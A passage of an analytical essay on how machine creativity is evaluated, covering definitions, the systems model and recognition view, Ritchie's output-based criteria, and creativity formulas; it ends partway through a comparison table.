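# Evaluating machine creativity with and without its social context

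## What it means to call a work or a machine creative

Machine creativity means computer programs producing poems, pictures, music, designs, theories and other things that people would call creative if a person had made them. Boden (2009) recalls in *Computer Models of Creativity* that creativity was among the aims in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer school, which many people treat as the birth of artificial intelligence. By 2009, major galleries had shown drawings by Harold Cohen's program AARON, and David Cope's program Emmy had composed music in the styles of Bach, Chopin and Mahler. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, now write a passable sonnet in seconds.

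There is much less agreement on how to judge such work. Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2018), in *Evaluating Computational Creativity*, found no consensus on method. They quote Colton and Wiggins, who define the research field by systems that "exhibit behaviors that unbiased observers would deem to be creative". The definition does not specify who the observers are, what they know about the maker, or what else they have read or seen.

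### One poem, three verdicts

Suppose a language model writes a short poem in the style of China's Tang dynasty. A researcher runs the poem through a scoring program, shows it to a panel of readers who do not know where it came from, and then submits it to a magazine. Each of these steps has real counterparts.

The scoring program might be an LLM judge, a large language model that rates outputs in place of people. *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025) used LLM judges to score Tang-style poems by three models, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma, and the judges rated the three nearly equal. Two scholars of classical Chinese poetry then scored 150 of the poems, 50 from each model, on the same five-part rubric and placed Qwen far ahead of the other two. The LLM judges agreed with the scholars more closely on meaning than on form, and as a group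 they missed Gemma's breaches of prosody, the rules of sound for such verse. Two scholars make a small panel, but whether a line breaks a rule of prosody is close to a matter of fact, so the LLM judges appear to have been wrong about Gemma's prosody.

*The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry, reviews earlier tests of whether people can tell machine poems from human ones. In a 2017 experiment by Hopkins and Kiela, readers misattributed 48.6% of the human poems and 53.8% of the machine's. A 2018 test of a system named Deepspeare, with 1,000 crowdworkers and one expert, found an accuracy of 53%, where chance would give 50%. Deepspeare's poems were rated higher for rhyme and metre, and the human poems for emotion and readability. The blind panel's verdict on the imaginary poem would therefore depend a good deal on which of these qualities the researcher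 asked about.

A magazine may also care who wrote a work. On 3 December 2026 The Martello Journal (2026), a literary magazine, published an apology, *We Got Hosed*, for printing material that its editors were by then "very confident" a language model had generated. Three days earlier, an anonymous email had accused the contributor, a recent winner of many awards, who denies the accusation. The text had stayed the same while the editors' belief about its origin changed. Other institutions have decided differently. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* lists a Slovak poetry collection by "Liza Gennart", which two people produced by training the early language model GPT-2 on 2,108 Slovak works, then selecting and lightly editing its poems. The collection won the country's annual prize for the best original book of poetry.

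The three verdicts can differ because of errors, such as the missed prosody, or because they are about different things. A program measures whatever its designers built it to measure. Readers on a blind panel report how they respond to the words, and an editor decides whether this work, from this author, belongs in the magazine.

### The standard definition

Most psychologists who define creativity use what they call the standard definition, under which something is creative if it is both original and effective (or valuable). Benedek (2026), in *Creativity*, explains novelty as how uncommon, different or surprising a thing is, and effectiveness as whether it suits the task or people value it. The usual reason for requiring both goes back to Kant's remark that there can be "original nonsense", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) cites as an early form of the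 idea. The definition excludes a random string of letters, which is new but worthless, and a perfect copy of a great poem, which is valuable but not original.

Some philosophers reject the value condition. Hills and Bird argue that an elaborate torture device may be creative even if it kills its victims too quickly to be any good as torture. But novelty alone is a very easy standard for machines to meet. Boden points out that a computer can make new combinations of stored ideas forever, and that the hard part is getting it to make interesting ones.

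Turning the definition into a number takes further choices. Say that a judge scores originality and effectiveness from 0 to 1. The random string gets 0.9 and 0, and a competent, rather ordinary poem gets 0.45 on both. Averaging gives each of them 0.45, which is absurd. Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, propose a weighted geometric mean instead. In its general form that is

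creativity = O^w × E^(1−w)

where O is originality, E is effectiveness and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on originality. A zero on either criterion now gives zero overall, so the string drops out and the poem keeps its 0.45. But somebody still has to choose w. A poem with 0.9 for originality and 0.3 for effectiveness scores about 0.72 if w is 0.8, and about 0.37 if w is 0.2.

The psychologist Simonton (2015) asks four questions of any creativity assessment: what its criteria are, how it scales them, how it combines them and who does the assessing. The standard definition answers only the first, with two criteria, novelty and effectiveness. Simonton would split novelty into originality and surprise, making three. Even when everyone accepts the definition, the choice of assessor can change the result because, as Benedek notes, what counts as novel and effective depends on time, culture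 and the evaluator's background.

### New to the maker and new in history

Whether an idea is original depends on whose earlier ideas it is compared with. Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, calls an idea psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, even if others have had it before. A P-creative idea is also historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody has had it before, so far as anyone knows.

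The standard example is Newton and Leibniz, who each worked out the calculus independently. At most one of them can have been first, but it would be odd to call the other uncreative, because the calculus was new to him too. Who came first matters to a historian of mathematics studying H-creativity, but not to a psychologist studying how a mind arrives at such an idea.

Boden gives the example of a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The remark is imaginative even though Shakespeare made the comparison first. In an exception that matters for machines, Boden adds that one might withhold the credit if an adult had steered the conversation and introduced some of the key ideas.

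Programs have produced results of both kinds. Some have rediscovered scientific laws that people found centuries ago, so those results could only be P-creative. In the 1980s a program designed a three-dimensional silicon chip that earned a patent, which requires that an invention not be obvious to someone skilled in the field.

Language models make the idea of "new to the maker" harder to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts a program's output as psychologically new if it is new relative to the program's own past productions. A line that appears word for word in a model's training text could pass that test the first time the model printed it. That can't be right if Newton deserves credit because he did not copy. A better test would compare the work with everything its maker has taken in, which is what the girl has read and heard, or the model's training text plus the prompt.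 Few people outside the company that built a model can search all of its training text.

### Person, process, product and press

In 1961, Mel Rhodes reported that the 40 definitions of creativity and 16 of imagination he had collected fell into four strands, now known as the four Ps. Person covers the creator's traits and habits. Process is what the creator does when creating, and product is the result. Press is the environment, so called because it presses on the person.

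In *Four PPPPerspectives on Computational Creativity*, Jordanous applies the scheme to machines. The "person" becomes the program, or perhaps the program together with its programmers, and the process becomes its algorithm or its exchanges with users. Computer scientists had concentrated on product and, to a lesser extent, process. By Jordanous's count, nearly three quarters of the papers at the field's main conference in 2014 mentioned nothing social or interactive.

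"Press," however, has been used in two senses. Rhodes was concerned with how surroundings act on people while they create, as Jordanous notes, and not with how the world receives the result. Lamb and colleagues use the word more widely, for the surrounding culture that influences makers and also judges their work, and they describe press theories as studies of what leads a culture to view something as creative. Rhodes's sense covers a generous deadline but not a hostile review of the finished book, which is press only in the wider sense.

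### Four meanings of "context"

The phrase "social and situational context" is looser still. It can mean at least four things.

Context can mean the reference set, which is the existing works that an evaluator compares with a new work. These usually come from a domain, the body of works, rules and knowledge that the new work joins, such as chemistry or jazz. A program with a reference set of a thousand Tang poems may judge a line to be new when a scholar would recognise it from a poem outside that set. Every evaluation of originality needs a reference set, even if it ignores the rest of the work's context, because a work can only be new relative to other works.

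Context can also mean the people who judge a work. Sometimes the judges are the field, meaning the people (such as editors, critics, curators and referees) and institutions that decide which new works enter a domain. Recognition is a field's judgment that a work is creative. A panel of crowdworkers is not a field in this sense, though its opinion may be worth having. Context also includes what judges believe about the maker. A source label is what judges are told about who or what made the work, whether or not it is true. Cope found that many people dismissed Emmy's music, or refused to hear it, because no human had composed it.

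Uptake is what happens to a work after it is made. People may buy, cite, imitate, teach or forget it. Uptake can come long after the work itself. Boden gives the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor whose contemporaries reviled him for saying that handwashing would prevent childbed fever.

Finally, context can mean the maker's working situation: the brief, time, tools, feedback, rewards and collaborators. This is what Rhodes originally meant by "press". For the Slovak collection, it includes the two people who chose and edited the poems. A reader who sees only the finished book cannot tell how many poems they rejected.

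An evaluation can take in some of these and leave out others. The three verdicts on the imaginary poem do so in different ways.

| Evaluation | Comparison works | Judges | Uptake | Working situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring program | A stored collection, or whatever the program learned from | None, or an LLM judge in their place | Left out | Left out |
| Blind panel | Whatever the panel members happen to have read | Readers with no source label | Left out | Left out, unless the researcher controls it |
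| Magazine | What the editors have read and published | Members of the field, often with an author's name in front of them | Begins with publication | Enters through rules on the use of AI |

This is why "does context matter?" has no single answer. Someone can consistently think that the reference set is essential and the sales figures are irrelevant.

### Four claims an evaluation may support

The purpose of an evaluation determines what it has to include. People who report that "AI is creative" may be making any of four claims.

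The most modest claim is that a particular output is creative. One poem is enough to support it, given a reference set and some way of judging value.

The claim that a system reliably produces such outputs is a bigger one, and supporting it requires a sample that nobody has picked for quality and a count of the failures. Kamome Ashizawa, a Japanese writer on Yu's list, made 101 stories with AI in three weeks, and one of them won an award in 2022. Ashizawa had written most of the winning story, while the other hundred were mostly machine-written. The award is evidence about that story but provides very little evidence about the software. The 150 Tang-style poems are better evidence of reliability because the researchers drew them at random from each model's work.

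A third claim is that the system is a creative agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes whether a computer could behave as if it were creative, by producing new and valuable things, from whether it could genuinely be creative. It accepts as reasonable the claim that programs already behave this way. Whether a computer could genuinely be creative depends on how the things it produces come about. Several philosophers hold that only an agent can create, because "creative" is a word of praise. A snowflake may be new and beautiful, but nobody made it. On this view, a program that deserves neither praise nor blame for its poems is not yet creative, however good they are. Many psychologists never mention such a condition, and a few writers call even trees or evolution creative. Boden regards the question as philosophical and, for now, unanswerable, and higher scores for a program's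 poems would not answer it.

The last claim, that a system equals people, requires a comparison with a specified group of people. Benedek reports a common division into everyday, professional and eminent creativity, and a program might match one group and fall well short of another. The computer scientist Seymour Papert used to warn against the "superhuman human fallacy", the habit of declaring that AI has failed because it can't do what most people can't do either. Equality also requires more than readers being unable to tell the system's work from people's. In the Deepspeare test, readers could barely tell the two apart, but the human poems still rated higher on emotion and readability. A comparison also has to establish whether the people and the machine had the same brief, time and help, which mostly doesn't matter for the claim about a single output.

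### Three views

People who disagree about how to evaluate machine creativity tend to hold one of three positions.

- On the recognition view, which draws on the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's model of creativity as an interaction between individual, domain and field, recognition is part of what creativity is, so that an unrecognised work is at most original.
- On the output view, one can judge creativity from the properties of what a person or machine produces.
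- On the panel view, which has its best-known instrument in the consensual assessment technique, where experts rate works separately, independent agreement among suitable judges is a sufficient measure of creativity.

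## The view that recognition is part of creativity

Before he held the recognition view, Csikszentmihalyi assumed, like most psychologists, that creativity happened inside individual minds. He recalled in a 1996 lecture, published as *Creativity and the Evolution of Culture* (1997), that he had begun studying creativity with this assumption over thirty years earlier. He followed a group of young artists in Chicago to see how they worked and developed. Some of the most promising gave up art for ordinary jobs, while others, who seemed to lack the usual creative traits, kept going and eventually made works that people hailed as important. The young women at art school showed at least as much creative potential as the men, yet twenty years later several of the men but none of the women had achieved outstanding recognition.

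He concluded that something outside the women was holding them back, and he built a model of creativity that included it. But two explanations fit the finding. The women may have made less work, or less ambitious work, because they had less time, money or encouragement. Or galleries and critics may have passed over work that was equally good. Only the second explanation involves recognition. Under either one, the study needed a measure of promise that did not depend on recognition, because otherwise the result would not have been puzzling.

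### How the systems model works

Csikszentmihalyi's systems model consists of a person, a domain and a field. One of his examples of a field is accountancy, and a new bookkeeping method can illustrate the model's steps.

1. An accountant learns the existing rules of bookkeeping, which are part of the domain. Without them she would have nothing to change.
2. She varies one of the rules. She may be unusually flexible or stubborn, or just lucky.
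3. Other accountants, who are the field, adopt the new method or ignore it.
4. If they adopt it, it goes into manuals and training courses. The domain now holds the change, and the next generation of accountants starts from there.

In his collected papers, *The Systems Model of Creativity* (2014), Csikszentmihalyi cites an estimate that a genuine discovery takes seven years on average to reach the textbooks of most domains. The field can also support work before it is made. When the merchants' guild of Florence wanted new bronze doors for the Baptistery, it appointed a jury of 34 experts and chose six finalists. It paid their costs and living expenses for a year while each made a trial panel. The winner, Lorenzo Ghiberti, was in his early twenties and almost unknown. Csikszentmihalyi thinks that the early Renaissance in Florence owed more to patrons like these than to any sudden rise in the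 number of gifted people.

He draws the model from biological evolution. A mutation produces a variation in one organism, the environment selects which variations survive, and genes pass them to the next generation. In culture, the person produces the variation, the field selects and the domain transmits. Selection can be severe. Over half a million Americans gave their occupation as "artist" in the census before the lecture, but when a national survey asked people how many living artists they knew, the average answer was less than two, and most respondents mentioned Picasso, who had already died.

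The analogy shows why studying inventors alone can't explain cultural change. It gives less support to the idea that a work needs a field's approval to be creative. A helpful mutation can die out by accident, for example if the only animal carrying it drowns, and a biologist could still call it helpful, given the environment. Similarly, a painting that burned before any critic saw it might have been creative, given the tastes of the time. Csikszentmihalyi uses the word "creativity" for the whole cycle, but someone else could accept every part of his model and use the word only for the initial variation.

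### A weak claim and a strong one

The lecture contains two claims about society's part in creativity. The weak claim is that without some form of social valuation, nobody could tell a creative idea from a merely bizarre one. An equation for teleportation may impress a layman even though any mathematician would recognise it as gibberish. Csikszentmihalyi thinks that even psychologists who care only about individuals must accept at least this claim.

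The strong claim is that there is no way, "even in principle", to separate society's reaction from the person's contribution. Until somebody validates the work, he says, "we might have originality but not creativity". This is a claim about what creativity is, unlike the weak claim, which is about how people find out what is creative.

Csikszentmihalyi uses Van Gogh as an example. A hundred years before he wrote, he says, the canvases were "just the hallucinatingly original works of a sociopathic recluse". They became creative only when later artists, critics and collectors interpreted them by new aesthetic criteria. He therefore criticizes the fashion for sneering at the bourgeois who let Van Gogh die penniless, because it assumes that we would have known better. He calls the question of whether Van Gogh would have been creative even if nobody ever knew it "too metaphysical" for science,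 and sees no reason to ask it if it has no answer even in principle.

This argument does not establish Csikszentmihalyi's strong claim. If the question has no answer, a scientist should decline to say whether Van Gogh was creative in 1890. Csikszentmihalyi does answer it, because saying that the paintings became creative later implies that they were not creative before. In a 1998 chapter that repeats the argument, he describes the position as a convention that makes it easier to understand how new ideas enter a culture. That is easier to defend, since a convention only has to be useful, but it means that people who prefer a different convention are not making a mistake.

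Csikszentmihalyi's better argument is a response to Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. In 1985 Simon claimed that a program named BACON deserved to be called creative because it could derive laws such as Kepler's, and its results were indistinguishable from results that everyone calls creative. His critic replied with the case of a forger who copies a Rembrandt so exactly that nobody can tell the two canvases apart. The paintings may be equal in skill and beauty, but only Rembrandt's is creative, because it changed painting at a time when those changes were new. Csikszentmihalyi concludes that nobody can tell whether an object is creative just by looking at it.

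That conclusion is compelling, but it is about the reference set, the earlier works used for comparison. The forgery fails because Rembrandt's painting already existed, which would be true even if he had shown it only to the forger.

Gregor Mendel is a stronger case for the view. The usual story is that he discovered how traits pass from parents to offspring in the 1860s and other scientists took about forty years to notice. Csikszentmihalyi follows the historian Augustine Brannigan, who argues that the experiments were not contributions to genetics when Mendel did them. In 1900, William Bateson and other evolutionists were looking for a mechanism to explain discontinuous inheritance, and their theory gave Mendel's results an importance that even he had not seen. If Brannigan is right, the work gained part of its value only when it was recognized. By contrast, Semmelweis's handwashing prevented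 childbed fever whatever his colleagues thought of it. So the strong claim is more plausible where a work's value depends on how other people interpret it than where it depends on whether the work has its intended effect.

### Creativity as a perceived quality

Colton, Cook and colleagues reach a similar position in *On Acid Drops and Teardrops*, based on how people use the word "creativity". They build software that paints and designs games, so who gets to call it creative is a practical question for them.

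They begin with John Locke's distinction between primary qualities, such as mass, which belong to an object, and secondary qualities, such as colour, which depend on a perceiver. They hold that creativity is more like colour. In their view, a statement that someone is creative has no truth value apart from context, perception and interpretation. They add that creativity is "essentially contested", the philosopher W. B. Gallie's term for a concept whose proper use people will always dispute. Two people who argue over whether a picture is an oil painting agree about what the words mean, but they may not agree about what "work of art" means when they argue over whether the picture is one.

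Finally, Colton and colleagues compare some judgements of creativity to the words "I pronounce you husband and wife", which become true by being said. When Nicholas Serota, for many years the director of the Tate galleries, says that an artist is unusually creative, most listeners have no firm opinion of their own and defer to him. Colton and colleagues think that such a statement can make the artist creative. An authority can likewise make software uncreative by calling it uncreative.

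The comparison with colour supports only a weaker claim. On a common account of colour, a ripe tomato in a dark cupboard is still red, because it would look red to a normal viewer in daylight. A quality can therefore depend on perceivers even when nobody is perceiving it. The comparison with marriage is weaker still, because a registrar has the legal power to marry people, whereas Serota had only influence. Colton and colleagues also treat "X is creative" as shorthand for "most people agree that they perceive X to be creative". That is a claim about public opinion, and Serota could have been wrong about it when he spoke, even if his statement later persuaded people. If people will always dispute what creativity is, no director can settle the question for long.

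The statement "This program is creative" is still incomplete, because it leaves out who is judging and what they know about how the program works. Someone who holds only the weak claim can accept this.

### Can a dead painter become creative?

*Criterial Problems in Creative Cognition Research* recounts how the psychologist Robert Weisberg compared Van Gogh with Ernest Meissonier in 2015. Meissonier painted small, highly detailed scenes of Napoleon and his armies. He won prizes at the Paris Salon every year and received prestigious commissions. By the middle of the twentieth century few people remembered him, and his work is now mainly of historical interest. The strong claim implies that, after their deaths, Van Gogh became creative and Meissonier stopped being creative.

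Csikszentmihalyi accepts that a person's creativity can depend on later recognition. For centuries people thought Botticelli a coarse painter, until critics such as John Ruskin saw his work as anticipating modern feeling. Csikszentmihalyi suggests that these critics are as indispensable to Botticelli's creativity as Botticelli was. He also thinks that such reversals are more common in the arts than in the sciences. He says that fewer of the early Nobel laureates in literature than in the sciences still count as creative.

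People can acquire new properties after they die. They can become grandparents, for example, and authors can become influential. If "creative" meant something like "influential", Van Gogh's case would not be puzzling. But people also use the word to explain success, as when they say that critics came to admire Van Gogh because his paintings were so creative. On the strong claim, this explains very little, because the admiration is part of what makes the paintings creative. Noba, an online psychology textbook, lists Van Gogh, Mendel and the poet Emily Dickinson as "neglected geniuses", a phrase that only makes sense if they were already geniuses when they were neglected.

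This objection does not affect the weak claim. Someone who holds that claim can say that Van Gogh was creative all along, and that critics recognized it only after decades and a change in taste.

### Rival fields and closed ones

Fields often disagree about which work deserves recognition. In *Creativity, Genius, and Creative Genius*, Simonton observes that films made as art win more awards, while films made as entertainment earn more money. Either awards or earnings could count as recognition. Csikszentmihalyi deals with a similar problem by distinguishing levels. Inside a company such as Motorola, engineers propose ideas and managers select among them, and then customers judge what the company sells. A device that the managers chose may still fail with customers.

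Creative software adds to the groups whose recognition might count. *Stakeholder Groups in Computational Creativity Research and Practice*, by Colton, Pease and colleagues, lists researchers, funding bodies, artists, critics, journalists, philosophers, educators and the public, each with its own beliefs and goals. A defender of the recognition view can reply that a work is creative for one field at one date and not for another. This reply is consistent, but it means that "this work is creative" is incomplete without a field and a date, just as "this town is to the north" is incomplete without a reference point.

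Judges sometimes agree. Simonton reports a rating of Western artists based on how much space eleven standard reference works gave them. The space given to each artist was so consistent across the works that the combined measure had a reliability of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. But people who write reference works read one another, so their judgments are probably less independent than they look.

A field can also be corrupt. For almost a generation, Trofim Lysenko was the only gatekeeper of botany and genetics in the Soviet Union, and he selected ideas more for their ideology than for their biology. The strong claim implies that the theories Lysenko approved were creative in the Soviet Union at the time. Csikszentmihalyi does not draw this conclusion. He writes that Lysenko was eventually "revealed a fake", which implies that Lysenko was already a fake while he was the gatekeeper.

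The choice of judges is a problem for the weak claim too. Anyone who uses social valuation to distinguish the creative from the bizarre has to decide whose valuation to trust, and *Criterial Problems in Creative Cognition Research* raises the further question of who should judge the judges. But on the weak claim, a bad field merely misjudges creativity, so one can still say that Lysenko gave the wrong answer.

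A field can shut some people out before they make anything. Csikszentmihalyi mentions that Latin and Greek once served to keep most Europeans out of professional training. Someone who never learns a domain is unlikely to change it, and then there is no work to argue about. But suppose a woman paints an original picture and the galleries refuse to hang it because a woman painted it. The strong claim implies that her picture is original but not creative, so she cannot complain that the galleries overlooked creative work. This must be wrong, because it turns the galleries' prejudice into a fact about the picture. Csikszentmihalyi himself describes the women from the art schools differently, saying that external factors were "inhibiting the expression of creativity in women", as if the creativity were there to express.

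A defender might answer that the picture had potential and that a fairer field would have recognised it. That is sensible, but it replaces actual recognition with a different standard, the judgement suitable people would make if they looked.

### Creativity without value

Weisberg drew a more radical lesson from Van Gogh and Meissonier. Judgements of value change, so any definition that includes value allows a person's creativity to change after death. He therefore proposed defining a creative product as one that is novel and intentionally produced, whether or not it is ever of value to anyone. On this definition, Van Gogh was creative in 1890, and no later critic could increase or reduce his creativity. The requirement of intention excludes a monkey at a typewriter.

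Weisberg's definition also counts many other things as creative. *Criterial Problems in Creative Cognition Research* borrows from Boden a sentence about thirty-three blind, purple-spotted giant hedgehogs living in the Tower of London. The sentence is new, so anyone who writes such a thing on purpose has produced something creative under the definition, and Weisberg acknowledges that this follows.

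In a 2018 commentary, the psychologist David Harrington urged researchers not to adopt the proposal. He argued that they would have trouble determining novelty objectively, and he could not see how they would use such a measure if they had one. Weisberg replied that these were not the problems Harrington thought they were, and that Harrington had not dealt with the main difficulty, creativity that changes after a person's death. In *Novel & worthy*, the philosopher Sánchez-Dorado (2020) defends the value condition against a similar proposal by Hills and Bird. She argues that creativity is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. "Cruel" is a familiar example, since calling an act cruel both describes the act and condemns it.

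The hedgehogs seem a serious drawback of Weisberg's definition, which also does not make creativity quite as permanent as he wants. Suppose an archivist found that an unknown painter had worked in Van Gogh's manner ten years before him. Van Gogh's claim to historical novelty would weaken, more than a century after his death. That would at least correct an error, because he would never have been first. On the strong claim, a change of reputation does not correct an error, because there was no earlier fact for anyone to get wrong.

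The weak claim allows a middle course that keeps value in the definition and treats later judgments as better evidence about that value. This works well for Semmelweis but less well for Van Gogh, because it was mostly the criteria that changed in his case, and the new criteria were not obviously more correct than the old ones. Weisberg's difficulty therefore applies to the weak claim as well, at least in the arts.

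### What the view implies for machines

The recognition view is favourable to machines in one respect, because it sets no condition on what happens inside the maker. Simonton notes that, under the systems model, even a lucky discovery is creative if the field accepts it. He gives the example of Alexander Fleming, who found the antibacterial effect of a mould that had contaminated his dishes while he was on holiday. In his 1988 reply to Simon, Csikszentmihalyi wrote that whether an outcome is creative depends on the judgement of "whoever has the power to legitimize new discoveries", and not on the process. A program whose work enters a domain would therefore qualify as creative.

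In the same reply, he wrote that a creative program would also have to choose its own problems and be able to refuse the ones people gave it. These conditions do not follow from the systems model, though they may be reasonable ones for calling a system a creative agent. The same tension appears in a 2018 update of the model, in which Csikszentmihalyi and Daniel Gruner held that AI was not intrinsically creative because it depended on its programmers. In *AI and the social construction of creativity*, Atkinson and Barker (2023) find this surprising in a model that otherwise includes so little about psychology.

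The view is strict in other respects. A machine-written poem that nobody has published or shown to anyone has no score, because no field has had the chance to accept or reject it. The same goes for people. Most of the half a million American artists have not changed any domain, and most people who write poems never publish one. Anyone who uses the strong claim to deny that a program is as creative as people therefore has to say which people, since an unpublished human poet has no score either.

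A creativity score can also change while the output stays the same. If publication in The Martello Journal made the disputed contributor's work creative, the work presumably stopped being creative when the magazine apologized. Anyone claiming that a system produces creative work would then have to specify a date and a field. To show that the system does so reliably, a researcher would have to count how many of its submissions the field accepted, and keep counting as opinions changed.

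Machines may also come to judge creative work. Atkinson and Barker argue that AI already does some of a field's work, because it filters what people find and see. An LLM judge that rates poems for a research paper is not part of any field. If a magazine let the same model reject submissions, the model would become part of the field. On the strong claim, its verdicts would then help determine which poems were creative, even when it misread the prosody.

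Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring, usually rate outputs that no field has yet seen. On the strong claim, such a benchmark can measure only originality relative to its own reference set. A higher score could not show that one system was more creative than another or than a person. On the weak claim, a benchmark can provide evidence of creativity if its scores predict what a competent field would accept. Researchers can test that prediction against fields' real decisions. They can also use simulations of the systems model and experiments on success in cultural markets to study how fields reach those decisions.

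## The view that the output is enough

On the output view, the work itself is enough to judge whether it is creative, regardless of whether any field has accepted it or what happened inside its maker. Someone who holds this view would read an unpublished poem and decide whether it is creative. On the strong form of the recognition view, the same poem could be original but not creative, no matter who or what wrote it.

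The most detailed defence of this view is *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program*, by the computer scientist Ritchie (2007). Ritchie starts from how people judge one another. Nobody can observe the mental and emotional processes by which a novelist writes a novel. Readers routinely call novelists creative based on the novel, other novels, and perhaps knowledge of which of those the novelist had read. Ritchie argues that if "creative" is to keep its ordinary meaning when applied to programs, people should judge programs on the same kind of evidence and ignore their inner workings.

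Ritchie also warns against circular reasoning. Researchers want to find out which kinds of program behave creatively. If they define a program as creative only if it imitates evolution, they can never discover that such programs are more creative than others, because their definition already makes it true. To test the idea, they need a measure of creativity that doesn't refer to how the program works.

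A third argument is about fairness. Simon Colton rejects the output view for visual art, but in his position statement *Creativity versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems* he grants that judging only the products would be ideal for his field, because then "there can be no prejudice" against programs. He thinks this already works for jokes and scientific hypotheses. People can find a joke funny without knowing how anyone came up with it.

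The first argument is weaker than it looks, because people care about the process when they can find out about it. A novelist who turns out to have used a ghostwriter loses credit, though the novel stays the same. Jordanous cites experiments in which judges made assumptions about the process even when they saw only the product. The argument about circularity is better, since it does not depend on how people judge each other.

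### Ritchie's criteria

Ritchie starts with a set of results, R, produced by a program. Human judges rate each result from 0 to 1 for typicality and for value. Typicality is the extent to which the result is an example of the intended kind of thing, such as a poem, and value is how good it is. Ritchie included typicality because programs of the time often failed at it. Joke generators, for example, produced many sentences that nobody would recognise as jokes. The researcher then chooses thresholds for calling a result typical, atypical or good.

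The judges do not rate novelty. Instead, a result can be novel by being atypical, which means it departs from the norms of its genre, or by being absent from the inspiring set, I, which contains the works that influenced the making of the program. These could be examples the programmer had in mind or a database the program draws on. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is the training text. Ritchie avoids asking the judges whether a result is "original" because he hopes to measure whether it is new to the program (Boden's P-creativity), not whether it is new in history.

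There are eighteen criteria, and most are ratios. If G is the set of good results, A is the set of atypical ones and |X| is the number of items in a set X, the main ones are:

- the share of results that are good, |G| / |R|
- the share that are good and atypical, |G ∩ A| / |R|
- the share of good results that are atypical, |G ∩ A| / |G|
- the share that are not copies, 1 − |R ∩ I| / |R|
- the share of new results that are good, |G − I| / |R − I|
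- the share of new results that are both good and atypical, |(G ∩ A) − I| / |R − I|

Suppose a programmer builds a program from a book of poems, and the program writes ten verses. Six are good, meaning they pass the value threshold, and three of those six are atypical. Two of the good, typical verses are copies of poems in the book. That leaves eight new verses, of which four are good.

In one variation of this example, the inspiring set also includes a pamphlet of experimental verse that the programmer gave the program, and two of the three good atypical verses come from it. In another, the inspiring set is the original one, but the raters are different. They dislike experimental verse and fail two of the three good atypical verses.

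| Ratio | Original | Larger inspiring set | New raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good / all | 6/10 = 0.60 | 0.60 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| Good and atypical / all | 3/10 = 0.30 | 0.30 | 1/10 = 0.10 |
| Good and atypical / good | 3/6 = 0.50 | 0.50 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Not copied / all | 8/10 = 0.80 | 6/10 = 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Good and new / new | 4/8 = 0.50 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| Good, atypical and new / new | 3/8 = 0.38 | 1/6 = 0.17 | 1/8 = 0.13 |

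The verses are the same in all three columns. Taking the pamphlet into account changes only the ratios that involve copying or newness, and this corrects a mistake, because those two verses were never new. Every ratio except the one for copying changes with the new raters, but it is hard to say that either group of raters is mistaken.

Real scores shift in the same way. Ritchie describes a test by Pablo Gervás, whose program WASP wrote 168 short stanzas modelled on a sixteenth-century Spanish sonnet, which volunteers then rated. From the same set of ratings, 24% of the stanzas were good with a threshold of 0.7, 50% with a threshold of 0.5, and 68% with a threshold of 0.3. Gervás calculated typicality from a stanza's syntax and its number of lines. With the ratings unchanged, the ratio of good atypical stanzas to good typical ones ranged from 0.05 to 0.52, depending on how much weight he gave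 to syntax and to number of lines.

Taking a threshold from people's work makes it less arbitrary. Haenen and Rauchas, who tested a program that writes melodies, used the average rating that their judges gave to human melodies, and 8 of the program's 21 melodies scored higher. They also found one melody that was atypical but good, and concluded that the program could produce creative melodies. One melody out of 21 supports a claim about that melody, but tells us little about what the program does reliably. Ritchie's ratios are meant to measure that, since they count the failures too.

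Ritchie meant the criteria as a set from which researchers can choose, according to what they mean by "creative", to build a profile of a program's behaviour. He did not intend programs to score as highly as possible on all of them, which would be impossible because some scores rise with typical results and others with atypical ones.

### A program that passes by copying

Ventura, in *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems*, imagines a program called RASTER, whose task is to make recognisable black-and-white pictures. It fills a grid with random dots and compares the grid with a random picture from the web. If the two are not nearly identical, it starts again. RASTER would need an absurd amount of time, but every picture it produced would be recognisable. Only three of Ritchie's criteria usefully apply to it, and it passes all three.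 Ventura is sure that RASTER is not creative, and suggests adding a measure of efficiency, such as the share of attempts that a program keeps.

Efficiency seems to me the wrong diagnosis.

RASTER outputs only near-copies of pictures already on the web, so its pictures are not really new. They still count as new in the evaluation because Ventura leaves the web out of the inspiring set, on the grounds that it does not guide the search. Ritchie's criteria also miss near-copies, because they count a result as a copy only if it is identical to a work in the inspiring set. Ritchie admits this weakness and suggests counting anything within a chosen distance of the set. With that change, and with the web in the set, RASTER would score close to zero for avoiding copies. The example is therefore a stronger objection to using a narrow inspiring set than to judging creativity by output.

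### One formula for chess and painting

Yang and Tuzhilin (2026), in *Towards Defining, Measuring and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications*, propose a single number in place of a profile. They follow Boden in requiring that a creative thing be new, valuable and surprising, and they multiply the three:

C = N^α × V^β × S^γ

N is newness, V is value and S is surprise. The exponents are weights, which Yang and Tuzhilin estimate from data separately for each domain. As with Kim and Runco's geometric mean, a zero on any component gives zero overall. Yang and Tuzhilin's example is a keyboard with its letters rearranged. It is new, and somebody may want it, but nobody is surprised that letters can be rearranged, so it is not creative.

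They treat newness and surprise as separate because a work can be very new without being very surprising, and vice versa. *The Magnificent Seven* differs greatly from *Seven Samurai* because it moves the story from feudal Japan to the American West, but the
result is not very surprising. Changing only the last word of "To be frank, I'd have to change my personality" to "name" creates a surprise that turns the sentence into a joke.

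The same formula applies in both domains, but the measurements differ. The table gives distances between numerical representations of the moves or images.

| | Chess move | Painting |
|---|---|---|
| Newness | 1 if the move appears in no earlier game in the collection, otherwise 0 | Distance from the most similar earlier painting |
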